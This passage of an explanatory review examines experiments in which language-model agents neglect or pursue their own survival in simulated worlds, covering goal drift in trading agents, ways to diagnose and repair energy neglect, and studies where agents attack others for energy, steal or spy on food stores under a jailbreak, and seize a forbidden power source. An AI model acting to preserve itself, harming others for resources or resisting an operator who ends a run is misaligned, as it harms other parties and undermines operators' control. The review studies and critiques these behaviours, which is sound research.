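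Arike and colleagues put pressure on the agent in two ways. In some runs, they showed it emails and news articles that contained arguments for the other goal but no orders to change. In others, they prompted it to pursue profits temporarily, as a means to its real goal of reducing emissions, and then switch back. The temporary phase lasted 2 to 64 steps, and the longest runs exceeded 100,000 tokens. A third set of runs combined the two methods.

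They measured drift through actions by comparing how the agent spent its money with and without pressure:

drift through actions = φ(baseline) − φ(test)

where φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks that serve its assigned goal. An agent that normally invests 80% of its budget this way and invests 60% under pressure gets a score of 0.2.

They also measured drift through inaction, which is the agent's failure to sell the stocks it bought for the temporary goal:

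drift through inaction = ψ(test) − ψ(baseline)

where ψ is the share of the final portfolio still in those stocks. Negative values count as zero in both formulas, so scores run from 0 to 1. The researchers repeated each experiment with 20 seeds.

The table summarizes the results for the four models. The first column of results comes from runs in which the prompt simply stated a profit goal and the emails argued for lower emissions.

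| Model | Drift through actions under pressure | Drift after pursuing a temporary goal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 0.9 | None through actions in 240 runs; 0.72 through inaction in the hardest setting |
| GPT-4o | Above 0.9 | Substantial, growing with the length of the temporary phase |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 to 0.6 | Almost none through actions, but growing through inaction |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5 to 0.6 | Substantial after 16 steps, even without pressure |

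The result for Claude 3.5 Haiku in the last column comes from runs without adversarial emails. The hardest setting for Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined adversarial emails with a temporary phase of 64 steps.

Stronger wording of the goal almost eliminated the drift in the first column. The agent was now told that profit was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions completely. The more capable models, which had drifted most, improved most with this wording. The wording of the emails also had an effect. Emails that explained how the agent could help pension funds, for example, drew it away from its goal more effectively than blunt demands did.

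The strong wording did not prevent drift after a temporary goal. Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through actions, even though the prompt told agents to sell the high-emission stocks. This is the study's closest parallel to survival neglect, because an agent that lets its energy run out also fails by leaving something undone. But these agents had no survival need, so the similarity is only in how they failed.

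At the end of each run, Arike and colleagues also asked the agent to state its goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong one. GPT-4o mini usually named the wrong goal or a mixture of the two, so its failure went beyond not acting on a goal it could still state.

### Why the agents drifted

Arike and colleagues tested whether distance from the original instructions caused the drift. They replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift barely grew with length and was much lower for every model, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's drift through inaction.

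This shows that distance alone isn't enough, but it doesn't rule out dilution. A model may easily ignore thousands of copies of the same token, whereas real emails and trading decisions are relevant to the choice it must make. In the attention example, the repeated tokens could have very low scores.

In another test, the agent kept its portfolio and original prompt but lost the rest of its context before the switch. Drift then no longer increased with the length of the temporary phase. The agent still had to manage the same number of stocks, so the increase must have come from the accumulated history, not from the growing complexity of the portfolio.

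To find out what in the history mattered, Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's past responses with meaningless strings while keeping the incoming messages. Models drifted more as the number of meaningless responses grew, and those that had drifted most in the original runs tended to be the most affected. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their past responses, but most of these correlations weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call the result only suggestive.

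The researchers also swapped histories between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history than when it continued its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted through actions when it continued GPT-4o mini's history, which it never did with its own. A better history evidently helps, perhaps because it contains reminders of the original goal. But the differences between the models remained large, and most of the individual changes were again not statistically significant.

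### Newer models inherit drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiments with newer models, including GPT-5-mini. It used an even more explicit prompt and a drift measure that returns to zero if an agent corrects its portfolio. Only the older GPT-4o mini drifted noticeably under 30 steps of pressure.

The newer models did worse when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognized the right goal but had trouble following it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to it.

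Recovery was harder after a long temporary phase. When GPT-4o mini had pursued a temporary goal for 32 steps and then continued for ten more, only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within another ten. Most of the other models named the right goal and invested new money correctly, but kept the stocks that served the old goal. These models are much stronger than Gemma2, but they too failed to act fully on what they knew, and the failure was again an omission.

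Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the original prompt after 15 steps without announcing it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in most runs. So for some models, the pattern of past actions can outweigh an instruction that is present in full at every step.

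GPT-5-mini, the model whose agents all died in Emergence AI's town, followed the original prompt in every run when a later message gave the opposite goal. But it also depended more on explicit wording than the other models did. It failed to fully correct a drifted portfolio when the prompt didn't state that the whole budget, including stocks it already held, had to serve the goal, and did so consistently when the prompt included that requirement.

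Most models' results varied widely between runs, and Menon and colleagues used only ten seeds per experiment. They also tested a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first even when others were in greater danger. The effect of an inherited history was very different there, so the results from the trading simulation may not transfer to a world with energy and recharging.

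### Looking for these causes in a survival log

The analyst should start with the exact prompt from the last turn when the agent could still have saved itself, and check whether it contained the energy level and the rule about death. Andon Labs applies a similar test in Vending-Bench 2. Because models often misremember prices, it normally counts a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the model's context window at the time.

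If the scaffold reprints the energy level every turn, forgetting that level can't explain the neglect. This applies to the GPT-5-mini agents in Emergence AI's town if the software worked as described, but they could still have forgotten what they had learned about how to recharge.

Other text can outweigh the need even when the agent can see its energy level, and the agent's actions should show what it did instead of recharging. If it acts on its energy level when it has no pressing task but ignores the same level whenever it has a proposal to judge or a deadline to meet, other text in the same turn is outweighing the need. If it writes that it must recharge and then does something else, it has noticed the need, and the problem lies between its reasoning and its choice of action.

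If accumulated history affects the agent, the effect should grow over the run, so the analyst can compare turns with similar energy levels but different amounts of history. An agent that heads home on 70% of low-energy turns early in the run and on 20% later has changed in a way that the energy level alone can't explain. The invented surveyor's log can't be used for this comparison because its energy fell only once. The percentages don't show whether the extra text diluted the energy line or the agent was copying its earlier behaviour, since both become more likely as the history grows. A change in the agent's stated goal would suggest drift, but an unchanged one wouldn't rule it out, because an agent can keep stating the right goal while its actions serve another.

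The low activity in the GPT-5-mini town gives little support to the idea that the agents dropped survival for another goal, either at once or through drift. The lack of explicit directions for recharging fits the evidence better, because Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini resists competing messages but may not carry out a requirement that the prompt leaves implicit.

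## Separating the causes by experiment and repairing them

Several causes of survival neglect leave the same pattern in a log. Someone whose agent keeps running out of energy can separate these causes only by changing the conditions and running the agent again.

### Running a scripted agent first

The first step is to run the scripted agent described earlier for as many turns as the language model agent, to show that survival is possible.

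A script can walk home and recharge, but it can't write a pitch that wins votes, which is a problem in a world like Emergence AI's town, where income depends on persuading others. The analyst can get around this by paying the script a fixed income, such as the credits per day that agents earned in a town where every agent survived. If the script survives on that income, the analyst can pay the failing agent the same amount. If the agent still dies, too little income wasn't the cause.

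### Three measurements

The second step is to measure the energy level at which the agent first acts to restore its energy, the delay between a warning and that action, and the share of its actions that earn or restore energy.

The first number has to be compared with the lowest energy level at which the agent can still leave and get home, which is 10 for the invented surveyor. An agent that sets off at 40 has six turns to spare, while one that sets off at 10 will die if it loses a single turn.

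The delay is harder to average, because an agent that dies without responding has no delay to measure. Leaving out the runs where this happens makes the agent look faster than it is. Suppose it responds after 1, 2 and 4 turns in three runs and dies without responding in two more. The average of the three measured delays is about 2.3 turns, but the median of all five runs is 4, because the two missing delays must be longer than the rest.

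A high share of earning actions suggests that the agent is trying and failing, as the two larger models in the Energy Society did. But a low share doesn't prove neglect, because the surveyor needs only about a tenth of its turns to walk home and recharge, as long as it has credits. The share the script needs is therefore a better standard than any fixed percentage.

Counting these actions from the record of tool calls is safer than asking a language model to label them. When Akkil and colleagues used a model to look for deception, it flagged 28 actions in the mixed town and 16 in the Gemini town, of which the towns' records confirmed 12 and 5. Some requests to the labelling model also failed, and the software then silently marked a whole batch of 50 actions as clean. An analyst who used a model to measure recharging could therefore mistake a failed request for an agent that did not recharge.

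### Changing one thing at a time

The third step is to change one feature of the prompt or the world and keep everything else the same. Masumori and Ikegami did this by adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the rules in some runs. In Emergence AI's town, an analyst would also need to switch off the live news and weather. Akkil and colleagues say that doing so makes experiments repeatable.

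Some experiments change two possible causes at once. When Hansen and colleagues removed the round of recommendations, Qwen3-8B went from shutting down in every competitive run to shutting down in one of five. But writing recommendations uses a lot of energy, so removing the round both took away a source of advice and saved energy. To separate the two effects, the researchers could keep the recommendations but let agents write them without using energy.

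The table shows how each change should affect survival if a given cause is at work. "Yes" means the agent should live clearly longer, "partly" means the effect should be smaller or depend on the details, and "no" means there should be little or no effect.

| Change | Can't afford energy | Doesn't know how to restore it | Doesn't regulate it | Role or task outweighs it | Long prompt dilutes it | Copies its past actions | Earnings come too late to attract it |
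|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the price of energy | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Pay earnings immediately | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Name the restoring action | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Replace the status line with an instruction to keep energy above 30 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Move the energy line to the end of the prompt | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
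| Remove the role text | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Delete the history | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Swap in an equally long history from an agent that recharges | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | No |
| Use another model | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Comparing two rows can identify a cause that one row alone can't. Deleting the history should help whether the agent suffers from context dilution or copies its past actions. Replacing it with a borrowed history of the same length should help only an agent that copies, provided that the prompt already explains how to recharge. An instruction should help both an agent that doesn't regulate its energy and one whose role outweighs energy regulation, but removing the role should help only the second.

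Emergence AI changed only the model, which is the least informative change because models differ in all these ways at once.

Causes can combine. An agent might not know how to recharge and also have a role that keeps it busy. Telling it the recharge action or removing the role would not save it alone, but doing both would. If no single change works, the analyst should try pairs of changes.

A good first test for GPT-5-mini would be to add directions for recharging, about ten words long, to the prompt's energy line, since the prompt already gives directions for the other three needs.

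### Counting worlds instead of agents

Because the ten agents in a town share an economy, their fates are not independent. A standard formula estimates how many independent trials they are worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of agents, and ρ is the correlation between their fates, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if all the agents live or die together. Ten agents are equivalent to about 5.3 independent trials if ρ is 0.1, about 1.8 if it is 0.5, and one if it is 1. A single town in which everyone dies isn't enough to estimate ρ, because a shared collapse and ten separate failures produce the same final count.

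If each independent trial has a chance p of survival, the chance of seeing no survivors in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest value of p that this result leaves plausible, at the usual 95% level, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For a shared world, a trial counts as a survival if at least one agent lives.

| Result | Independent trials | Highest plausible chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| One shared world, no survivors | 1 | 95% |
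| Five independent worlds, no survivors | 5 | 45% |
| Ten agents in ten separate worlds, no survivors | 10 | 26% |
| 29 independent worlds, no survivors | 29 | 10% |

One extinct town therefore shows that extinction can happen, but is almost no evidence of how often it does. Five extinct towns out of five are just enough to conclude that such towns die out more often than not. The repeated runs by Akkil and colleagues are better evidence than a single run, but nobody can calculate a limit on the extinction rate without knowing how many runs there were.

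Comparisons need fewer worlds if the effect is large. Suppose all five worlds with the original prompt die out and all five with a new prompt have survivors. If the prompt made no difference, chance would put all five surviving worlds under the new prompt once in 252 times. If only four of the new worlds had survivors, and still none of the original ones, the probability would be 2.4%, and with three it would be 8.3%. With one world per prompt and survivors only under the new one, it would be 50%. Testing all nine changes in the table, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, gives about a 37% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. Any change that seems to work therefore needs fresh runs to confirm it.

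Survival time is more informative than a count of survivors. In the Energy Society, Qwen3-8B lasted about five fewer rounds when there were fewer questions. The standard error of this difference, roughly how much it would vary by chance, is also about five rounds, so the drop may be due to chance. Qwen3.5-9B lasted about ten rounds longer without the recommendations. That gain is about 2.5 times its standard error, which makes it much harder to attribute to chance.

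Researchers who study small simulated foragers can do many more runs. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly et al. (2026) compared agents that divide their attention between needs in different ways, using 11 maps and 32 seeds per condition. Every agent had the same total amount of attention, so none could do better simply by having more.

The analyst can take the exact prompt from the last turn at which an agent could have saved itself, send it to the model 100 times, and count how often the model heads home. Changing one line and sending the prompt another 100 times directly measures that line's effect. This test costs far less than running ten language model agents for 15 days, but the result applies only to that moment in that run, so the analyst should repeat the test with prompts from several independent runs.

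### Letting the software restore energy

The simplest repair is to take the decision away from the model. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent System for Simulating and Analyzing Marketing and Consumer Behavior* (2025) describes simulated shoppers that could starve without anyone noticing. An agent might have only coffee for a meal, which restored too little energy, or plan to buy a smoothie that the shop didn't sell. The scaffold now restores every agent's energy overnight. If an agent's energy falls below 20 during the day, the scaffold also makes the model write a new plan from a stricter prompt about food. The paper's account of these repairs gives no figure for how many agents they kept from starving.

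Automatic recharging works whatever the cause of the neglect. Its main drawback is that it hides the original mistake without correcting it, so a shopper that never manages to buy food still looks healthy every morning. The scaffold should at least record each rescue as a failure. In the Energy Society, free energy would also remove any reason for the agents to write less.

A milder version leaves the recharging to the agent but restricts its other choices. Akkil and colleagues argue that a prompt is only a soft constraint, whereas software can block an action regardless of the model's reasoning. They are discussing forbidden actions, but the same method could apply here: when energy is low, a scaffold could block everything except going home and recharging. The agent would still need a credit to pay for the recharge.

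### Interrupting the agent at a threshold

Another repair interrupts the agent's plan when a need falls too low. *CitySim* (2025), a simulation of city life, sets a threshold for each of four needs and ranks them in the order hunger, safety, tiredness and company. A more urgent need can interrupt whatever the agent is doing. The scaffold also writes the dominant need into the part of the prompt that describes the agent's character, alongside the role that might otherwise outweigh it.

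The right warning threshold depends on how quickly the agent responds. Suppose that after a warning, the surveyor has a 30% chance each turn of setting off to recharge, and always completes the recharge once it leaves. A warning at 30 gives it five chances to leave before it is too late, so it survives 83% of the time. A warning at 50 gives it nine chances and raises its survival rate to 96%.

However, earlier warnings make the surveyor spend more credits. It pays one credit to recharge to 100, however much energy it has left, so a credit buys 55 units if it arrives home with 45 and 95 units if it arrives with 5. An agent that always recharged at 45 would need about 70% more credits for the same amount of energy than one that recharged at 5, which could kill it in a world where credits are scarce.

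### Choosing between several needs

Robots with several needs often serve the largest unmet one first. Heikkinen, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training*, used this rule in a simulated robot with three needs (thirst, hunger and curiosity). Each need has a set point of 0.5 and falls over time:

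H = 0.5 × e^(−t/τ)

where t is the time since someone last met the need, and τ is 10 for thirst, 12 for hunger and 8 for curiosity. The robot acts on the need with the largest value of 0.5 − H. It then asks for what it wants by babbling, and 28 human participants had to learn which sound meant which object. The experiment measured how well people and robot learned from each other, so it provides no evidence about survival.

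The rule also ignores which needs are fatal to neglect. Five steps after someone has met all three needs, the shortfall is 0.17 for hunger, 0.20 for thirst and 0.23 for curiosity. The robot asks for a toy before it asks for food or drink because curiosity falls fastest. In Emergence AI's town, the same rule would send an agent with 10% knowledge and 15% energy to the library, even though only running out of energy is fatal there.

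Even if every unmet need is fatal, the largest shortage isn't always the most urgent. In the grid world of *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026), an agent dies if its hunger, thirst or oxygen crosses a lethal limit. It has to enter water to drink, and each step there uses two levels of oxygen, while each step on land restores only one. A thirsty agent that is low on oxygen should stay on land for a while, even if thirst is its largest shortage. A safer rule would be to estimate how long the agent has before each need becomes fatal, subtract the time it takes to reach a remedy, and check that the remedy won't kill the agent sooner.

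### Language agents built around needs

Some designers build needs into the agent's whole routine. *Humanoid Agents* (Wang, Chiu and Chiu, 2023) gives agents five needs (fullness, fun, health, social contact and energy), each on a scale from 0 to 10. If a need falls to 3 or below, the scaffold turns the number into words such as "very hungry" and prompts the model to decide whether to change its plan for the day. An agent that is hungry three hours before dinner might then have a snack.

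To measure the effect, the researchers started eight characters with one need at zero and compared the time they spent on that need over a simulated day with the time they spent on it on a normal day. Time spent on the depleted need rose by an average of 156% for health, 56% for energy, 35% for fullness and 12% for social contact, but fell by 9% for fun. The changes varied widely among characters, with one hungry character spending 45% less time eating than usual and another spending 112% more.

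These figures show that the agents, built on ChatGPT 3.5, usually responded to a severe physical need. But both conditions used the same architecture, so the results don't show that the architecture works better than a plain prompt. The experiment also didn't measure survival.

The agents also judged whether an activity had met a need, and they were often too generous. They counted 34% of activities as good for their health, while human judges counted 4.9%. An agent that raises its energy level after a cup of coffee could starve while its prompt lists it as well fed. The agents judged fullness much more accurately, but it is still safer for the software to calculate the level of any need that can kill the agent if unmet.

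Later designs kept the basic idea. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) uses the same five needs. *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design* (2025) has the model estimate an agent's starting hunger and fatigue from details such as its age, health and the time of day. *Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-driven Autonomy* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces D2A, an agent that proposes and selects its own tasks to satisfy several desires.

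Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, object that agents of this kind only react when a level is low. Their system, ValuePlanner, gives a simulated household agent seven weighted values, including achievement, pleasure and physical security. A language model proposes and critiques goals, and a conventional planning program then works out the steps. If the program finds no plan, the goal is impossible in the current situation. This check would catch an order for a smoothie that isn't on the menu.

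In ten scenarios, ValuePlanner averaged 17.1 for the value its actions produced, against 11.9 for D2A and 7.6 for a simple agent that reasons one step at a time. An agent with an ambitious persona slept first if it started the day exhausted. But a language model assigned these scores, and they don't measure survival. The score is also a weighted sum, so enough achievement can make up for any amount of hunger. In a world where agents can die, the designer would have to set a minimum level for survival needs that no other value could outweigh.

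### Training the model to regulate its needs

Developers could also train a language model with homeostatic rewards. The successes described earlier involved simulated animals and robots, so they do not show how such rewards would affect a language model agent's survival.

Training could in principle help when an agent knows what to do but does something else, a problem that a clearer prompt may not fix. But training is the most expensive repair, and it requires the ability to change the model's parameters. Its effects are also the hardest to contain, because a trained preference for keeping its energy high might affect the model's behavior in other work, whereas a threshold in a scaffold applies to only one simulation.

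### Whether an agent should value its survival

The argument for supplying an agent with energy from outside is that its survival is usually the operator's responsibility. A company that wants a town surveyed can pay for the surveying agent's energy, so the agent doesn't need a preference for survival. Such a preference could do harm, because an agent that values energy for its own sake has a reason to take it from others or to resist an operator who wants to end the run.

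The argument for making an agent value survival is that a scaffold covers only the needs its designer foresaw. An agent that waits days for a chance to earn credits has to start preparing long before any threshold and weigh that work against its other aims. An agent with no concern for its own energy can also harm others, as the donations in the cooperative Energy Society probably did. Researchers who simulate people or animals may also want to study the concern for survival itself.

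An operator can get much of the benefit without giving the agent a preference for survival. A prompt can tell the surveyor to keep enough energy to finish the survey and to stop once it has published the results. This makes it explicit that the survey depends on energy, which should suit a model like GPT-5-mini that follows explicit requirements better than implied ones. To check whether the prompt worked, the operator can leave the agent running after the survey is finished. If the agent treats energy only as a means to finish the survey, it should let its energy run out.

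## When agents do act to survive: sharing, attacking and refusing dangerous tasks

Some agents maintain their energy without being told to survive, and a few kill other agents to get it. Masumori and Ikegami observed both in their August 2025 Sugarscape study, which ran eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google under a prompt that gave the rules about energy and death but no goal. They concluded that language models show something like a survival instinct. Their data support a weaker claim, because the models that fought to stay alive in one test often made fatal moves in another.

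### Finding food and having offspring

In the simplest test, one agent lived alone on the grid for 200 steps. All the models collected two to three times as much energy when the scaffold listed nearby objects by their coordinates as when it showed a text-character map. GPT-4.1 did best, reaching nearly 3,000 units, although 200 moves at 2 units each would have used only 400.

These models could find food when the prompt contained little else, but their success depended heavily on the format. A researcher who had tried only the drawn maps might have mistaken poor map reading for neglect of food.

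Agents could also reproduce, which used up 150 units. Masumori and Ikegami tested this only with GPT-4o mini, because a growing population made the model calls too expensive. The agents reproduced without being told to. Some saved up first, but most reproduced soon after they reached 150 units, which left them with almost no reserve. Food was plentiful enough that few died, but an agent mainly concerned with its own survival would have kept a reserve. Their behavior looks more like using an action as soon as the rules allow it than like self-preservation.

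In a larger test, up to 60 agents lived together for 1,000 steps and could share energy or attack each other. GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents shared less at times when they attacked more. GPT-4.1 mini agents kept trying to reproduce, rarely shared, and settled down once they had plenty of food.

### Two agents with nothing to eat

The most direct test of aggression gave two agents 20 units of energy each and no food. Killing the other agent could at most double an agent's remaining 20 or so steps. The table compares the normal prompt with the version that calls the world a simulation game.

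| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing | Attack, "game" prompt | Sharing, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
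| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some attackers announced their attacks beforehand. One sent the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Another justified its attack by writing that its neighbour had already attacked it. An attack in this world is supposed to kill its target, so either the earlier attack had failed or the model had made it up.

Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away, which shortened its own life. It did so without any group goal in the prompt, whereas the agents Hansen and colleagues tested in the Energy Society donated only when they had a group goal. In many other trials, the two agents searched for food together until both died.

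GPT-4o mostly stopped attacking when one sentence in the prompt told it that it was playing a game. Masumori and Ikegami argue that its attacks may therefore reflect a genuine survival instinct. It is just as plausible that the attacks depend more on the kind of story the prompt suggests than on a stable preference for staying alive. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often under both prompts. According to the published table, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking under the game prompt, but the accompanying text describes the reverse.

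### How little six trials can show

Masumori and Ikegami do not state the number of trials, but their figures reveal it. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth. Claude Sonnet 4 shared 0.333 times per trial on average, with a standard deviation of 0.816. Six trials give exactly these figures if the agents shared twice in one trial and never in the other five:

mean = 2 / 6 = 0.333

standard deviation = √[(5 × 0.333² + 1.667²) / 5] = 0.816

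GPT-4.1 mini's average of 2.83 shares under the game prompt likewise comes from a single trial with 17 gifts.

GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials under the normal prompt and in one of six under the game prompt. If the choice of prompt made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 8% of the time. Five attacks in six trials are consistent with a true attack rate anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The five models that never attacked under the normal prompt could each have a true rate as high as 39%, by the same formula used for extinct towns.

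Counting the trials that include an attack also makes a weak tendency look strong. Two agents that stay still have about 40 turns between them before they run out of energy. If each had only a 5% chance of attacking on any turn, about 87% of trials would include an attack.

Masumori and Ikegami also write that larger models are more aggressive. But GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro under the normal prompt.

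### Walking into poison

In another test, the agent had 20 steps to go north and collect a treasure. In the dangerous version, the prompt also included a warning that the agent would have to cross a poison area and that stepping into it meant "you will die soon". A control version offered a safe path to the same place.

| Model | Compliance, safe path | Compliance, poison | Progress, safe path | Progress, poison |
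|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33.3% | 14.0 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 33.3% | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 14.0 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 33.3% | 14.0 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 12.7 | 6.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33.3% | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 14.0 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83.3% | 13.8 | 6.2 |

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each complied in all six trials on the safe path, but in only two of six with the warning. Chance is very unlikely to produce that drop in three models, so the warning almost certainly changed their behaviour. GPT-4o mini also complied in two of six trials with the warning, but it had complied in only three on the safe path.

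Masumori and Ikegami never define compliance. Progress appears to count steps north, and the usual 14 in the safe version is probably the distance to the treasure. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time in the dangerous version but got less than halfway. They evidently walked into the poison and died, so compliance must mean something like heading into the poison rather than collecting the treasure. Even that definition doesn't easily fit GPT-4o, whose average of 1.3 amounts to about eight steps over six trials. That is too few for its two compliant trials to have each gone more than six steps north, unless retreats count as negative progress.

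If no agent could reach the treasure alive, an agent that stayed out of the poison was better off and did no worse at its assignment. The prompt also didn't specify whether "soon" allowed enough time to reach the treasure, so the test measures an agent's guess about that as well as its concern for its life.

The models refused in different ways. GPT-4o spent an average of 11 of its 20 steps hesitating near the edge of the poison, moving sideways or otherwise not going north. Claude 3.5 Haiku made almost as little progress but hesitated for only one step.

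The results of the two tests are hard to explain by a single survival instinct that varies in strength between models. If there were one, the models that attack most often should enter the poison least often. But Gemini 2.5 Pro killed to live a few steps longer in half of its trials on one test, and walked into the poison in every trial of the other. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its energy away but usually refused to enter the poison. Only GPT-4o protected itself in most trials of both tests.

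### Instinct, imitation and a short list of actions

Masumori and Ikegami attribute this behavior to the reasoning about survival that fills human writing, which models absorb when they learn to predict text. They leave open whether the result is a real goal or sophisticated pattern matching. A model with a real goal should protect itself in unfamiliar situations too, while one that is matching patterns should do so mainly when the prompt resembles a familiar kind of story.

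Their prompt closely resembles one. It labels the agent's age as "steps survived", lists who has attacked it, and includes a request for its "thoughts and feelings". It also describes killing another agent as a way to get its energy. Every reply form includes a line for sharing and a line for attacking, so the model has to consider both at each step. An agent with no food in view and too little energy to reproduce can otherwise only move, wait or send a message.

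The researchers tried milder wordings, such as "attack" instead of "attack and kill", and report similar tendencies. This makes it less likely that one violent word caused the attacks, but the models still had the same short list of actions to choose from. A better test would keep the same rules and replace energy with points, death with the end of the run, and attacking with taking another player's points. If a model attacked under the original wording but didn't take points under the new one, the survival story would explain the attacks better than what the model stood to gain or lose.

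### Starving with food in hand

In *Survival Games* (ICML 2025), Chen, Zhou and colleagues made survival an explicit goal by telling a robot servant in its prompt that "avoiding death is always your top priority". The robots starved anyway, with most of their food uneaten.

The robot, its owner and a neighbour are trapped in a town with 15 units of food each and no way to get more. To stay healthy, each has to eat three units a day, in separate meals, so the food is enough for five days. Anyone who eats less loses one health point for each missing unit and dies at zero health points. The table shows averages over three runs per model.

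| Robot's model | Days survived | Food left at death | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.0 | 12.3 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 4.33 |
| GPT-4o | 2.0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2.3 | 12.0 | 0.33 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.3 | 10.3 | 0 |

This looks like the plainest survival neglect in any of these simulations, since the robots had the rules, the food and the time to eat it. The printed prompt may explain why. It describes the robot as a helper to its owner and mentions only one meal, dinner at around 5pm. In the printed plan for one day, the robot monitors the food supply, checks on everyone's health, helps its owner and eats once. A robot with three health points that ate only dinner would lose two points a day and die on the second day with 13 units of food left, which is close to the results for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

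The software may have contributed. The prompt required agents to state clearly when they were eating, so a meal they described vaguely might not have counted, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hallucinations disrupted the food system. The simulated humans, which ran on GPT-4o by default, also died with between 4 and 11 units left on average, so the problem was not specific to the robots or their role.

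DeepSeek-R1 committed the most ethical violations and lived longest, and Chen and colleagues suggest that unethical conduct may extend an agent's life. But the violations in these runs were mostly spying, with some deception and no theft, so they brought in no food. The simpler explanation is that DeepSeek-R1 lived longer because it ate more, since its food stock fell by 6.7 units and GPT-4o's fell by 3.

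Chen and colleagues then made the software feed any character that was about to starve but still had food. The robots now lasted six or seven days, and the software had to rescue them between 4 and 11 times. The researchers also tried a jailbreak, a prompt designed to override a model's safety training. The robots then schemed to get other people's food, and violations rose from zero to between 181 and 244, including 8 to 19 thefts. They still needed 6 to 10 rescues because they failed to eat the food they had.

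Some models planned violations when food was scarce, even without a jailbreak. When the robot started with no food, its owner with 10 units and the neighbour with 100, ten first-day plans by DeepSeek-R1 contained 36 violations, including 17 thefts. Plans by o4-mini contained two violations, and plans by DeepSeek-V3 contained none. Adding a prompt about ethics eliminated all the violations. These were only plans, however, and a robot without food could survive only by getting some from the others.

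*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) describes a similar escalation in agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Two agents quickly emptied a shared battery, each reasoning that it needed more power for the remaining turns. They then turned to a forbidden power source without trying to cooperate.

### Newer models under pressure

All the models in the Sugarscape study date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. *You Only Align Once* (2026) also uses a Sugarscape world, but its 100 agents survive by trading sugar and spice, so it does not repeat the attack test.

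Masumori and Ikegami's later study, *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), ran six agents on the real internet for about twelve weeks, using models that included Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Each call to a model used up part of an agent's budget, and an agent that exhausted its budget would die. The researchers removed the underlying software's default instruction not to pursue self-preservation and told the agents that they were artificial life.

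None of the agents earned enough to live on. The researchers gave them a starting balance of $600, then an allowance of $15 a day to keep them running. The first income any agent earned was $5, from a stranger who bought a book of its essays, which would cover eight hours at that rate. Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents and their surroundings. The agents were much worse at finding ways to support themselves than at solving problems they were given, and they could not use websites that require a phone number or a test for humans. Because the agents may not have been able to earn enough to survive, their failure to do so is not evidence of neglect.

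The researchers saw no harmful escalation, seizure of resources or attempts to escape containment. This is weak evidence of safety, since people monitored the agents and paid their bills, but it shows that scarcity doesn't always lead to violence.

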